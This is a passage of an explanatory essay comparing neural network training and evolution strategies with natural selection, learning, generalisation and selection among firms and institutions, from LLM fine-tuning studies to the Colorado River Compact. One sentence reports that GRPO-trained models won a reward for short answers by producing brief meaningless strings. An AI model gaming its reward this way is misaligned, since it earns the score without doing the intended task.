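Here I is the normalized incomplete beta function, which measures how much of a sphere's surface lies within the given angle of a point. An angle of 60 degrees is a modest target, since a small step in that direction improves performance half as much as an equally long step along the gradient. The chance that a random direction is at least this close to the gradient is one in four in 3 dimensions, about 6% in 10, and about 5 in 100 million in 100. Finding one such direction for a network with only 100 weights would take about 20 million random trials on average.

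Blind search can work with much less accuracy than this. Wherever the slope is not zero, half of all sufficiently small random changes reduce the loss, because the reverse of a harmful change is a helpful one. But a typical random step in 100 dimensions changes the loss by only about a tenth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and in a network with 124 million weights by only about a ten-thousandth as much.

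Kucharavy and his colleagues made random changes to the 9,854 weights of a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. About half of the changes improved the network when its weights were at their random starting values, but every change made it worse once it was at its optimum. Their algorithm, which keeps the best of 20 random changes at each step, trained the same kind of network to over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. They attribute this to the many directions in which changing the weights improves the network. Gradients from different batches of four images most often lay about 80 degrees apart, and a random change only has to come close to one of them.

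Keeping only the best trial wastes the information in the others. Suppose that a network has two weights and that its performance rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. Four trials give these results:

| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

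Multiplying each change to a weight by its result and adding the products gives 0.08 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. This two-to-one ratio gives the direction of the gradient, although none of the four trials pointed that way. The harmful trials contributed as much as the helpful ones, because when a change lowers performance, we can infer that the opposite change would raise it.

When there are many weights and the changes are random, averaging the trials tends to cancel their errors, while their small components along the gradient add up. On a smooth slope, averaging about one trial for every three weights typically gives a direction about 60 degrees from the gradient. For 100 weights, that takes 34 trials, compared with 20 million to find such a direction by luck. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of weights with averaging, but exponentially with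 luck.

Averaging resembles the way sexual reproduction favours mixable alleles, which do well on average across different genetic combinations. In the example, each change to the first weight receives credit for its average result across different changes to the second.

Kucharavy and his colleagues found that the angles between the random changes that improved their network looked like those between any random directions, and concluded that mixing such changes would be unnecessary and probably harmful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in almost 10,000 dimensions, two changes that share a small component along the gradient will still be nearly at right angles, and averaging them would strengthen that component relative to the rest. Their objection is stronger when steps are long enough for the landscape's curvature to matter, since a point halfway between two good solutions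 may be a bad one.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, turn this averaging into a training algorithm. The program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on a task. It then moves the original weights by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores. Because the method needs only scores, it also works where a gradient doesn't exist, for example when an answer is scored only as right or wrong.

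*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tests evolution strategies on fine-tuning, the further training of an already capable model. Researchers had long assumed that these methods would not work for large language models, which have billions of weights. Fine-tuning to improve reasoning usually relies on reinforcement learning, which also learns from scores but varies the answers instead of the weights. The model produces several answers by drawing tokens at random, and gradient steps then make the tokens in the better answers more likely. PPO and GRPO are the two main versions of this approach.

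The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that models from the Qwen and Llama families solved. The number in each name is roughly how many billion weights the model has.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best result with PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
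| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods ran for the same number of training evaluations, and in most cases evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning after less than 20% of them. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but kept the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. In another task, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies did not do this even without the penalty.

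*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported a comparison less favourable to evolution strategies, using Qiu's code for them and a different team's implementation of GRPO. The two methods came within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and the 1-billion-weight Llama model, with similar computing requirements. Qiu had found a similar gap on the Llama model, 2.3 points, but a gap of 22.5 points on the Qwen model. Since both studies used the same code for evolution strategies, the most likely explanation is that GRPO performed unusually badly in Qiu's study. Evolution strategies therefore look competitive on such tasks, but the evidence for a large general advantage is weak.

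It is still surprising that they compete at all, because Qiu and colleagues used only 30 noisy copies per step. Under the rule of one trial for every three weights, a model with 1.5 billion weights would need 500 million copies to get within about 60 degrees of the gradient. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports one explanation from other work, which is that the loss landscape curves in only a few directions during fine-tuning. If it is almost flat in the other directions, random errors in them do little harm to performance on the task.

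Errors that are harmless for one task may still damage other abilities. The second comparison found that models lost earlier skills under evolution strategies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports the proposed explanation that evolution strategies make larger changes and spread them over more of the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes this explanation. In its experiments, models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings, even when the weights changed a lot, and it attributes the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. It also found that models trained with evolution strategies were more likely than those trained with GRPO to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

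Running many noisy copies is slow on ordinary hardware because each copy needs its own set of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) sped this up by building the noise for each table of weights from two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the noise takes as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. With large populations, training became about a hundred times faster and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model. Results on reasoning tasks were competitive with GRPO. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that for tables of this width and a locally straight slope, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. Their variant, which tries each random change without trying its mirror image, improved results in 11 of 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion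 weights.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using only whole-number arithmetic and up to 1,048,576 noisy copies. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training method. The number of copies a blind search needs depends on the starting point. Thirty copies can improve a model that is already good, but the team found that training one from scratch required very large populations.

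In their theory, the averaged step also converges to the gradient step if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows, even for some landscapes with sudden jumps. In very large networks, an evolution strategy with small noise is therefore close to being a computationally intensive way of estimating a gradient. The name "evolution strategy" is also somewhat misleading, because the program discards every noisy copy at the end of each round, including the best, and starts the next round from a single set of weights that was not among those tested.

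### Where the two processes part

Ordinary training keeps only one variant of a network at a time. When small seeds returned to Daphne Major, some finches still carried the genes for small beaks, and selection could make those genes common again. If a network's training data change, there are no other variants to select from, so its earlier solution survives only if the new weights still contain it or someone has saved a copy.

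A lone network has nothing to recombine with either. Grimmer's equivalence covers only asexual populations, and most animals reproduce sexually.

The two processes also differ greatly in how precisely they assign credit to individual genes or weights. An animal's survival and number of offspring depend on its whole genome and a good deal of luck, so they are little guide to which gene made the difference. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates the gradient, produces a separate slope for every weight with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. For the network with 124 million weights, one batch gives 124 million slopes, while a blind trial on the same batch gives a single score. This is the main reason gradient descent can train networks that blind search could not train in any reasonable time.

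Training is more like selective breeding than the natural selection of wild finches, because people choose the loss and the data. A fixed data set also meets Grimmer's condition that fitness must not depend on rivals. In nature, fitness often does depend on rivals, as the competition among finches in the second drought showed.

Training a neural network is not natural selection in the causal sense, because no variants reproduce at different rates. The two share a mathematical form only under restrictive conditions, such as small steps and smooth landscapes. Selection in the full sense does occur around training, when researchers run many networks with different settings and keep the best.

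### Evolution or learning within a life?

Training may seem more like learning in an animal's brain than like evolution, because a single network changes in response to examples. A brain also adjusts the strength of its connections through experience, without reproducing. How it determines which connections to adjust is still an open question, so brains and neural networks are not known to share a learning algorithm.

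A network, however, usually begins with random weights, while an animal begins with a nervous system that already supports a great deal of behaviour. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies rather than from clever learning during life. On his account, two nested processes shape animals. Evolution changes the rules for building a brain over generations, and learning changes the resulting brain within one life. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both processes.

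If Zador is right, it is misleading to compare the enormous data sets of language models with what a child hears before learning to speak, because the child also benefits from what selection has built into the genome over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or so connections one by one, so the genome can only hold rules for growing them. Training, by contrast, sets every weight directly. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

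Some training methods have two nested processes. In meta-learning, an outer process looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, and an inner process does the learning. Grimmer refers to his earlier interpretation of one such method, MAML++, as a model of childhood mortality, in which each failed task carries a small risk of death. If that risk is *p*, a learner with *k* failures survives with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The logarithm of this probability falls by about *p* with every failure, so selection for survival favours starting weights that lead to few failures, much as training on a loss would. In this model, the ability to learn from experience evolves without the learner's experience entering the genome.

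Language models fit this division less neatly. Pretraining, their initial training on huge amounts of text, provides the starting point for fine-tuning, as evolution provides the starting point for a life. But pretraining produces a full set of weights rather than a compact set of rules, and fine-tuning keeps changing those weights by the same kind of step. Kucharavy and his colleagues compare fine-tuning itself to the evolution of a well-adapted population whose environment has just changed, so that most mutations are harmful and a few are useful.

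The answer depends on whether one compares mechanisms or roles. The mechanism of pretraining is closer to learning within a lifetime than to natural selection, because it repeatedly corrects a single system in response to examples. But pretraining also plays much of the role that evolution played for animals, by supplying abilities that later learning can build on. Anyone who uses evolution to predict something about trained networks, such as their goals, needs to specify which similarity the prediction relies on.

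## When does blind fitting work on cases it has not met?

Selection can only respond to conditions that have already occurred, and training can only correct errors on data that already exist. Populations and networks nevertheless cope with some new situations. Their success depends partly on whether a new case lies among the old ones (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Someone who knows a child's height at six and at eight can estimate it at seven by taking the midpoint. Extending a straight line through those two heights to age thirty would predict an adult well over two metres tall.

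### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks get most of their abilities from interpolation. They think a system with an enormous number of adjustable connections can closely fit densely sampled experience without learning the rules that produced that experience. They call this direct fit and regard evolution as the best-known example. When researchers find an apparently elegant principle inside a network, they argue, it mostly reflects the structure of the world the network was fitted to. They compare the search for such principles to explaining organs by a designer's purposes, as people did before Darwin.

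The demonstration uses a sine curve, a wave that repeats forever. A network had to predict the height of the curve at a given position x. It had three hidden layers of 300 units each, with about 180,600 weights. It trained on 10,000 points between −5 and 5 and was tested on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions lay on the curve inside the training range but went badly wrong outside it, although a formula with a single adjustable number would have been right everywhere.

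Inside the training range, the network could fit the curve without the formula because the training points were on average only 0.001 apart. Averaging neighbouring points works well even when they are much further apart. The curve's heights at x = 1.0 and x = 1.2 are 0.841 and 0.932, and their average is 0.887, close to the true height of 0.891 at x = 1.1. At x = 15, there were no nearby training points to average.

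Hasson and his colleagues then replaced the wave with an arbitrary wandering line between −15 and 15 that no simple formula describes. After training on 30,000 points, the same kind of network predicted new points along the whole line. The main attraction of direct fit is that more data widen the range in which interpolation works, even where there is no simple rule to find.

Whether a network fails outside the range of its training data depends partly on its design. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, built a repeating component into each unit, and their networks could continue a wave beyond the training data. However, this design works because the people who chose it expected a wave. Hasson and colleagues accept that a different design can help with particular curves but deny that any design will extrapolate well in general.

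Fitting the data closely does not guarantee even interpolation. In one experiment, a network learned to label images almost perfectly after researchers had shuffled the labels at random. It had memorised the list and could not label new images. With the correct labels, the same network learned the training images equally well and could also label new ones. This illustrates the first of five requirements for generalisation, meaning success on new cases, which is that the world must have a stable structure. The examples must also cover that world densely and widely, and the network must have enough dimensions to represent it. The network needs a suitable objective, since one can sort the same photographs by identity or by eyelash length. Finally, it needs regularisation, a pressure towards simpler or smoother solutions. This helps prevent overfitting, in which the network fits accidents of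 the training examples and does worse on new ones. In animals, the genome may supply much of this pressure, as Zador's work on innate wiring suggests.

Dense coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. Taking ten samples along each dimension requires 10 points on a line, 100 on a square and 10¹²⁸ in 128 dimensions. Direct fit can work for complicated data only because real cases fill a small and orderly part of the space. FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Hasson and his colleagues discuss, reduces each photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128 and places pictures of the same person close together. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it could also recognise people it had not seen in training. Hasson and his colleagues expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones.

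In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun dispute the use of the word "interpolation". By the usual geometric definition, a new case is interpolated only if it is a weighted average of known ones, which almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. Defenders of direct fit can reply that they mean closeness in some more relevant sense, but they then have to specify that sense before the test. Otherwise they could count every success as interpolation after the fact, and no result could refute the thesis.

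### Networks that find the rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a kind of learning that fits the thesis less well. They trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the unseen ones. They called this delayed success grokking. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

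Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting a full turn leaves 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents each number as an angle, combines the angles of a and b, and gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

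cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single whole number k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network used five values of k and added their terms, which widened the right answer's lead.

Nobody programmed this method. It developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised part. A penalty on large weights was important, consistent with the requirement for regularisation. When the researchers removed the five components from the network's calculation, its performance collapsed.

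This is strong evidence against one part of the direct-fit thesis, the claim by Hasson and his colleagues that rules may appear inside a network as by-products but that the network does not use them to extrapolate. Here the network used the rule to answer pairs it had not seen. However, this does not show extrapolation in the sense of the sine experiment. The test pairs were new combinations of the numbers from 0 to 112, all of which occurred in training, and the network cannot take a number outside that range, such as 200, as input.

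Large language models seem to mix the two kinds of solution. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit from 6 and 9, much as a person recalls an entry in a multiplication table. Together they give 95. Neither a memorised list of sums nor the method taught in schools describes this process well.

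A harder test uses tasks designed to be new. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players receive no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the collection was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

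Such scores show that trained networks can succeed at tasks whose particulars are new. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation, because a new game may combine elements that appeared many times in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. The model can also try a move and observe the result, which gives it fresh samples during the test, whereas the sine network had to predict distant points without seeing any of them. The difference between the two scores also shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score.

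### Can evolution generalise?

Selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, nevertheless suggest that evolution can use past experience to direct later change, as learners do. They argue that formal links between evolution and learning may help explain how populations become better at evolving.

The proposed mechanism is development, the process by which an organism's genes produce its body. Genes turn one another's activity up and down, and mutations can change how strongly they do so. Watson's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* gives the example of limbs. If forelimbs and hindlimbs vary independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and having only one pair of longer legs may be a handicap. If a shared control makes all four limbs vary together, one mutation can produce a taller animal that still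 walks well. Mutation is still blind, but past selection has changed which bodies it is likely to produce.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested when such a system copes with new environments. Their simulated organisms resembled insects with four body parts, such as antennae and forewings. Four traits determined the state of each part. A network of gene connections turned an embryo's gene activity into the adult's traits, and each environment favoured one target pattern. The benefit to an organism was

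benefit = ½(1 + agreement)

where agreement is the proportion of traits that match the target minus the proportion that do not. With 12 of 16 traits fully right and 4 fully wrong, agreement is 0.5 and the benefit is 0.75. The program kept a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment.

There were eight target patterns, all made from different combinations of the same parts. The population experienced only three of them, in turn. Afterwards the researchers froze the gene connections, started development from 5,000 random embryos and recorded the adults. The result depended on how often the environment had switched during the 24 million generations of evolution:

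| Generations between switches | Patterns that development came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three of the unseen patterns |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No rate of switching produced all eight patterns. In a longer run at an intermediate rate, the fit to past environments kept improving, while the fit to the whole family of environments improved at first and then worsened. The population was overfitting, because its development had incorporated the accidental combinations in its three past environments.

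The researchers then applied remedies from machine learning. Random noise in the targets delayed the overfitting, and a fitness penalty that rose with the square of each connection's strength limited it. A penalty proportional to the strength worked best, and development then produced all eight patterns. With a squared penalty, the pressure on a connection of strength 0.1 is only a ninth of that on one of 0.9, so weak connections persist. With a proportional penalty, the pressure is the same on both and can push weak connections to zero. Here the weak connections linked separate body parts and reflected accidents of the three past environments, while traits within a part had gone together in every environment. Too high a penalty destroyed the useful connections as well.

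This explanation does not require foresight, because a sparser gene network gives an immediate advantage. The new patterns were only new combinations of parts that selection had already favoured, and nothing in the simulation suggests that the population could have produced a part it had never needed. Sparse connections helped because the researchers had built the targets from independent parts. If the new environments had required unfamiliar links between parts, the same penalty on connections could have been a hindrance.

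Watson calls the capacity to learn an "inevitable product" of variation and selection acting on connections, but later simulations suggest that its benefits are much less reliable. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved populations in 105 pairs of alternating environments. In some pairs, populations evolved so that a few mutations could switch them from one target to the other, as the theory predicts. In others, a single organism could develop to match either target, depending on its starting conditions. Changing environments raised average fitness and made organisms more resistant to mutations, but had no consistent effect on the highest fitness reached. Sometimes adaptation to one environment left the population on a broad plateau of low fitness in the other, where most mutations made no difference and progress was harder than from a random start.

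Memory of old environments is also different from readiness for new ones. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports two ways in which populations of self-copying, mutating computer programs became quicker at adapting. Changes in what mutations tended to produce helped them readapt to environments they had already met, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones. With a higher mutation rate, a population tries more variants, which requires no knowledge of the new environment.

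The evidence from living organisms is mostly about memory. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues repeatedly forced bacteria to switch between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch between the states. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* reports that researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce very large "supersoldiers" that these species do not normally have, and interprets this as evidence of a developmental programme stored for 45 to 60 million years. Because both cases involve bodies or states that had succeeded before, they support the idea that lineages can store past solutions, but not the stronger claim that they can produce suitable new ones.

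Some studies link the variation available within a population to evolution over long periods, according to *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*. If development makes some changes easier than others, species may diverge mostly in those directions. Such a correlation cannot establish that past selection changed development in any useful way, because lasting selection in the same directions could have shaped both the variation within populations and the divergence between species.

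### A river divided in wet years

Institutions face the same problem when people write rules to suit past conditions and the conditions change. The Colorado River Compact of 1922, an agreement among seven American states, is a well-documented case. Its negotiators worked from about two decades of measurements, which suggested that the river carried more than 16 million acre-feet of water a year. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) The compact allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the four states of the upper basin and the same to the three of the lower basin. A treaty of 1944 promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

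Woodhouse, Gray and Meko (2006), in *Updated Streamflow Reconstructions for the Upper Colorado River Basin*, used tree rings to estimate earlier flows and confirmed that the allotments were based on one of the wettest periods in five centuries. The climate then changed as well. Udall and Overpeck (2017), in *The Twenty-First Century Colorado River Hot Drought and Implications for the Future*, found that flow in 2000–2014 averaged 19% below that of 1906–1999, and attributed about a third of the loss to higher temperatures. A longer record would have shown that the allotments were based on an unusually wet period, but it could not have revealed the later warming.

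The form of the rule made the shortage worse for some states. The upper states agreed not to reduce the flow to the lower basin below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. On the strictest reading, and leaving Mexico aside, they have 8.5 million acre-feet a year left when the river carries 16 million, but only 4.5 million when it carries 12 million. When the river's flow falls by a quarter, their share falls by almost half. In 1948 the upper states divided nearly all of their own water by percentage: 51.75% for Colorado, 23% for Utah, 14% for Wyoming and 11.25% for New Mexico. Those percentages still give a workable division at a flow that nobody had in mind in 1948.

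The contrast between the fixed amounts and the percentages only loosely resembles that between an overfitted rule and a simpler one that generalises, because no process tried many versions of the compact and kept those that fitted the measurements best. Negotiators with competing interests agreed on one text, and for decades the states used less than their full allotments, so the error had too little effect to prompt a correction. Kuhn and Fleck (2019), in *Science Be Dammed*, argue that officials had access to lower estimates of the river's flow and chose to disregard them. If so, part of the failure came from politics rather than from too narrow a sample.

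Later management of the river departed further from blind fitting. In 2007 the federal government adopted rules that would cut deliveries if it expected Lake Mead, the lower basin's main reservoir, to fall below 1,075 feet above sea level. The lake had not been that low since it first filled in the 1930s, so officials used computer simulations of the river and its reservoirs to write rules for a case they had never observed. The first cuts under these rules took effect in 2022.

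## Do institutions change by selection?

The rules for the Colorado River changed because officials rewrote them. Selection among institutions instead requires several versions of a rule or routine, some of which become more common because the people or organisations that use them last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators. In principle, selection can transform an industry or a society without anyone revising a rule.

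It could act on institutions by at least four routes:

| Route | What succeeds or fails | What people copy | How faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of organisations | Firms, schools and other organisations | The survivors' routines, as they hire staff and open branches | Fairly well, since an organisation can train and inspect its own staff |
| Imitation | Practices that observers associate with success | Whatever outsiders can see, buy or read, such as a pricing rule or a statute | Often poorly, if the practice depends on unwritten know-how |
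| Conquest or absorption | Clans, states and other groups | The winners' laws, language and offices | Usually in part, since the losers keep some customs |
| Migration | Communities that people join or leave | The norms of the community that receives them | Variably, since newcomers bring norms of their own |

An experiment with 17 textile firms in India shows that practices can spread much more easily within an organisation than between organisations. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, sent consultants to randomly chosen plants to introduce practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, those plants had dropped about half of the practices. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firms, but few had spread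 to other firms. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against any theory in which good routines spread quickly by imitation.

Copying between societies is often partial too. For example, people who adopt a neighbouring group's religion may blend it with their own. In a 2016 commentary, the philosopher Carlos Santana and his colleagues argued that selection between groups might not explain why people adopt some of another group's traits and not others.

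### Success without foresight

Economists developed the argument from the failure of organisations. Their textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics replied that managers know too little to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the criticism. Each decision a manager could take leads to a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but also a greater risk of ruin. Nobody can know in advance which plan will be most profitable, so "maximise profit" is not an instruction a manager can follow.

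Alchian's solution was to look at how the market selects firms, whatever their managers intend. Profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned the journey well. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will too, even if no traveller changes course.

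The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that this has not changed how many workers the firm uses. Firms that happen to use fewer workers for each machine now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average number of workers per machine falls. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for the whole change.

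Alchian started from this extreme case and then added managers who try to succeed by imitation and by trial and error. He thought many business conventions, such as a standard mark-up on costs, were codified imitations of earlier successes. Imitators also innovate by accident when they copy a rival badly and the mistake helps them succeed. He wrote that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

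Alchian's argument implies little about how good the surviving firms are. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. It may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Lasting a hundred years is therefore weak evidence that a firm is well managed, unless we know how many similar firms started.

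Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that firms are unlikely to stay in business for long unless their behaviour comes close to maximising profit, whether or not their managers calculate anything. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, just as a botanist may predict the position of leaves by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight.

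Later writers have often attributed something like Friedman's claim to Alchian. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, for example, says he held that the managers of surviving firms came close to maximising profit. Alchian himself held only that firms needed positive profits to survive, and he thought the evidence was strongly against the idea that trial and error would converge on an optimum. The historian Clément Levallois, in *One analogy can hide another* (2009), notes that evolutionary economists celebrate Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it for defending the maximising firm. Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to military analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

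In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and later work, the economist Sidney Winter set out what Friedman's argument would need. Firms must have lasting decision-making habits. If a firm makes a good choice this year by luck and a bad one next year, its growth does not make good choices more common. Profitable firms must also expand, which they won't do if their owners spend the profits or prefer to keep them small.

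Even when both conditions hold, selection can favour only rules that work in circumstances firms have already faced. Suppose one bakery always bakes 1,000 loaves a day and another calculates the most profitable number, which at today's price of flour happens to be 1,000. The two earn the same profit, so competition cannot favour the one that calculates. If the price of flour doubles, only the second will change how much it bakes. Economists assume that firms maximise profit largely to predict such responses, but here past selection gives them no reason to expect firms to respond as the assumption predicts.

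### Routines, search and growth

Winter and Richard Nelson built an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines for producing, investing and looking for improvements. A firm keeps its routines until it finds better ones, and the market determines which firms grow.

In one of their simulated industries, every firm makes the same product. Firm i has an amount of capital Kᵢ, such as machines, and a productivity Aᵢ, which is its output per unit of capital. It runs at full capacity, so

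output of firm i = Aᵢ × Kᵢ

The outputs of all the firms together determine the price, which falls as the total rises. Each firm then earns

profit per unit of capital = price × Aᵢ − production cost − research cost

A firm's research routine sets how much it spends on imitation and how much on innovation. The more it spends on either, the more likely it is to get a result. A successful imitation gives the firm the best technique in the industry, while a successful innovation gives it a technique drawn at random from those that current knowledge makes possible. The firm compares any new techniques with its current one and keeps the most productive. Profitable firms then buy more capital, as far as their profits and credit allow, while the capital of firms that do not invest wears out. The cycle then repeats.

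An example with made-up numbers separates the effects of growth and imitation. Two firms each have 100 units of capital, with productivities of 1.0 and 1.2. The price is 1 and total costs are 1 per unit of capital, so the weaker firm breaks even and the stronger one earns 20. If the stronger firm invests all of its profit and no capital wears out, the industry's average productivity per unit of capital rises from 1.10 to about 1.11. If the weaker firm then copies its rival's technique, the average rises to 1.20. Selection between the firms contributed less than a tenth of the total gain, and change within the weaker firm contributed the rest. Without successful imitation, however, the growing output would lower the price, and the weaker firm would begin to lose money and shrink.

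The model therefore combines selection between firms with directed variation inside them. Firms draw new techniques at random when they innovate, but they can test a technique before using it, whereas an organism cannot test a mutation in advance.

Nelson and Winter also simulated the growth of a whole economy and compared it with American data for 1909–1949. The simulations produced broadly realistic paths for output, wages and capital, although none of the simulated firms maximised profit. This supports the theory only weakly, because the standard model with maximising firms could fit the same data. But the result shows that a good fit to such data is poor evidence that real firms maximise profit.

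In some runs of the simulated industries, firms that paid for innovation lost ground to firms that only imitated, a result one would not expect from Friedman's argument. Innovators bore the whole cost of their research, but their rivals shared the benefit. Selection can thus eliminate a routine that the whole industry's progress depends on.

### How much productivity growth is selection?

Economists can measure selection between firms by following individual factories through census records. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, did this for American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Average productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs together, rose by about 10%. Their method is a relative of the Price equation that makes separate entries for factories that opened or closed. It divides the growth as follows:

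| Source of the growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Factories improved while keeping their old share of output | 48% |
| Output moved towards factories that were already more productive | −8% |
| Factories that improved also gained output, or the reverse | 34% |
| New factories were more productive than those that closed | 26% |

How much of this growth is due to selection depends on how the 34% is counted. A factory may have gained customers because it became more productive, or installed better machines because it was expanding anyway. Selection explains 18% of the growth if none of the 34% counts as selection, and 52% if all of it does. Under a different formula, which averages the shares of output at the start and end of the period, improvement within factories accounts for 65% of the growth and the other sources for 35%. Selection's share for this period is therefore between about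 a fifth and a half, depending on how it is calculated.

The result for shops was much clearer. A 2006 study by the same economists found that almost all labour productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops that replaced much less productive ones. National chains opened many of the most productive new shops, and many of those that closed were single-shop independents. This fits the findings from India, since a chain can copy its routines into every new branch, while an independent shopkeeper has to work them out from the outside.

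Such figures show a pattern of growth and closure but not its cause. Studies that use them also tend to treat productivity and fitness as closely linked. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, tested the link in industries with nearly uniform products, such as sugar and ready-mixed concrete, where they could separate the physical quantity a factory produced from the price it charged. They found that differences in demand mattered more for a factory's survival than differences in efficiency. Markets select for profit, and efficiency is only one source of it, so a wasteful concrete plant with no competitor nearby may outlast an efficient one with several.

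### Rules that benefit a group

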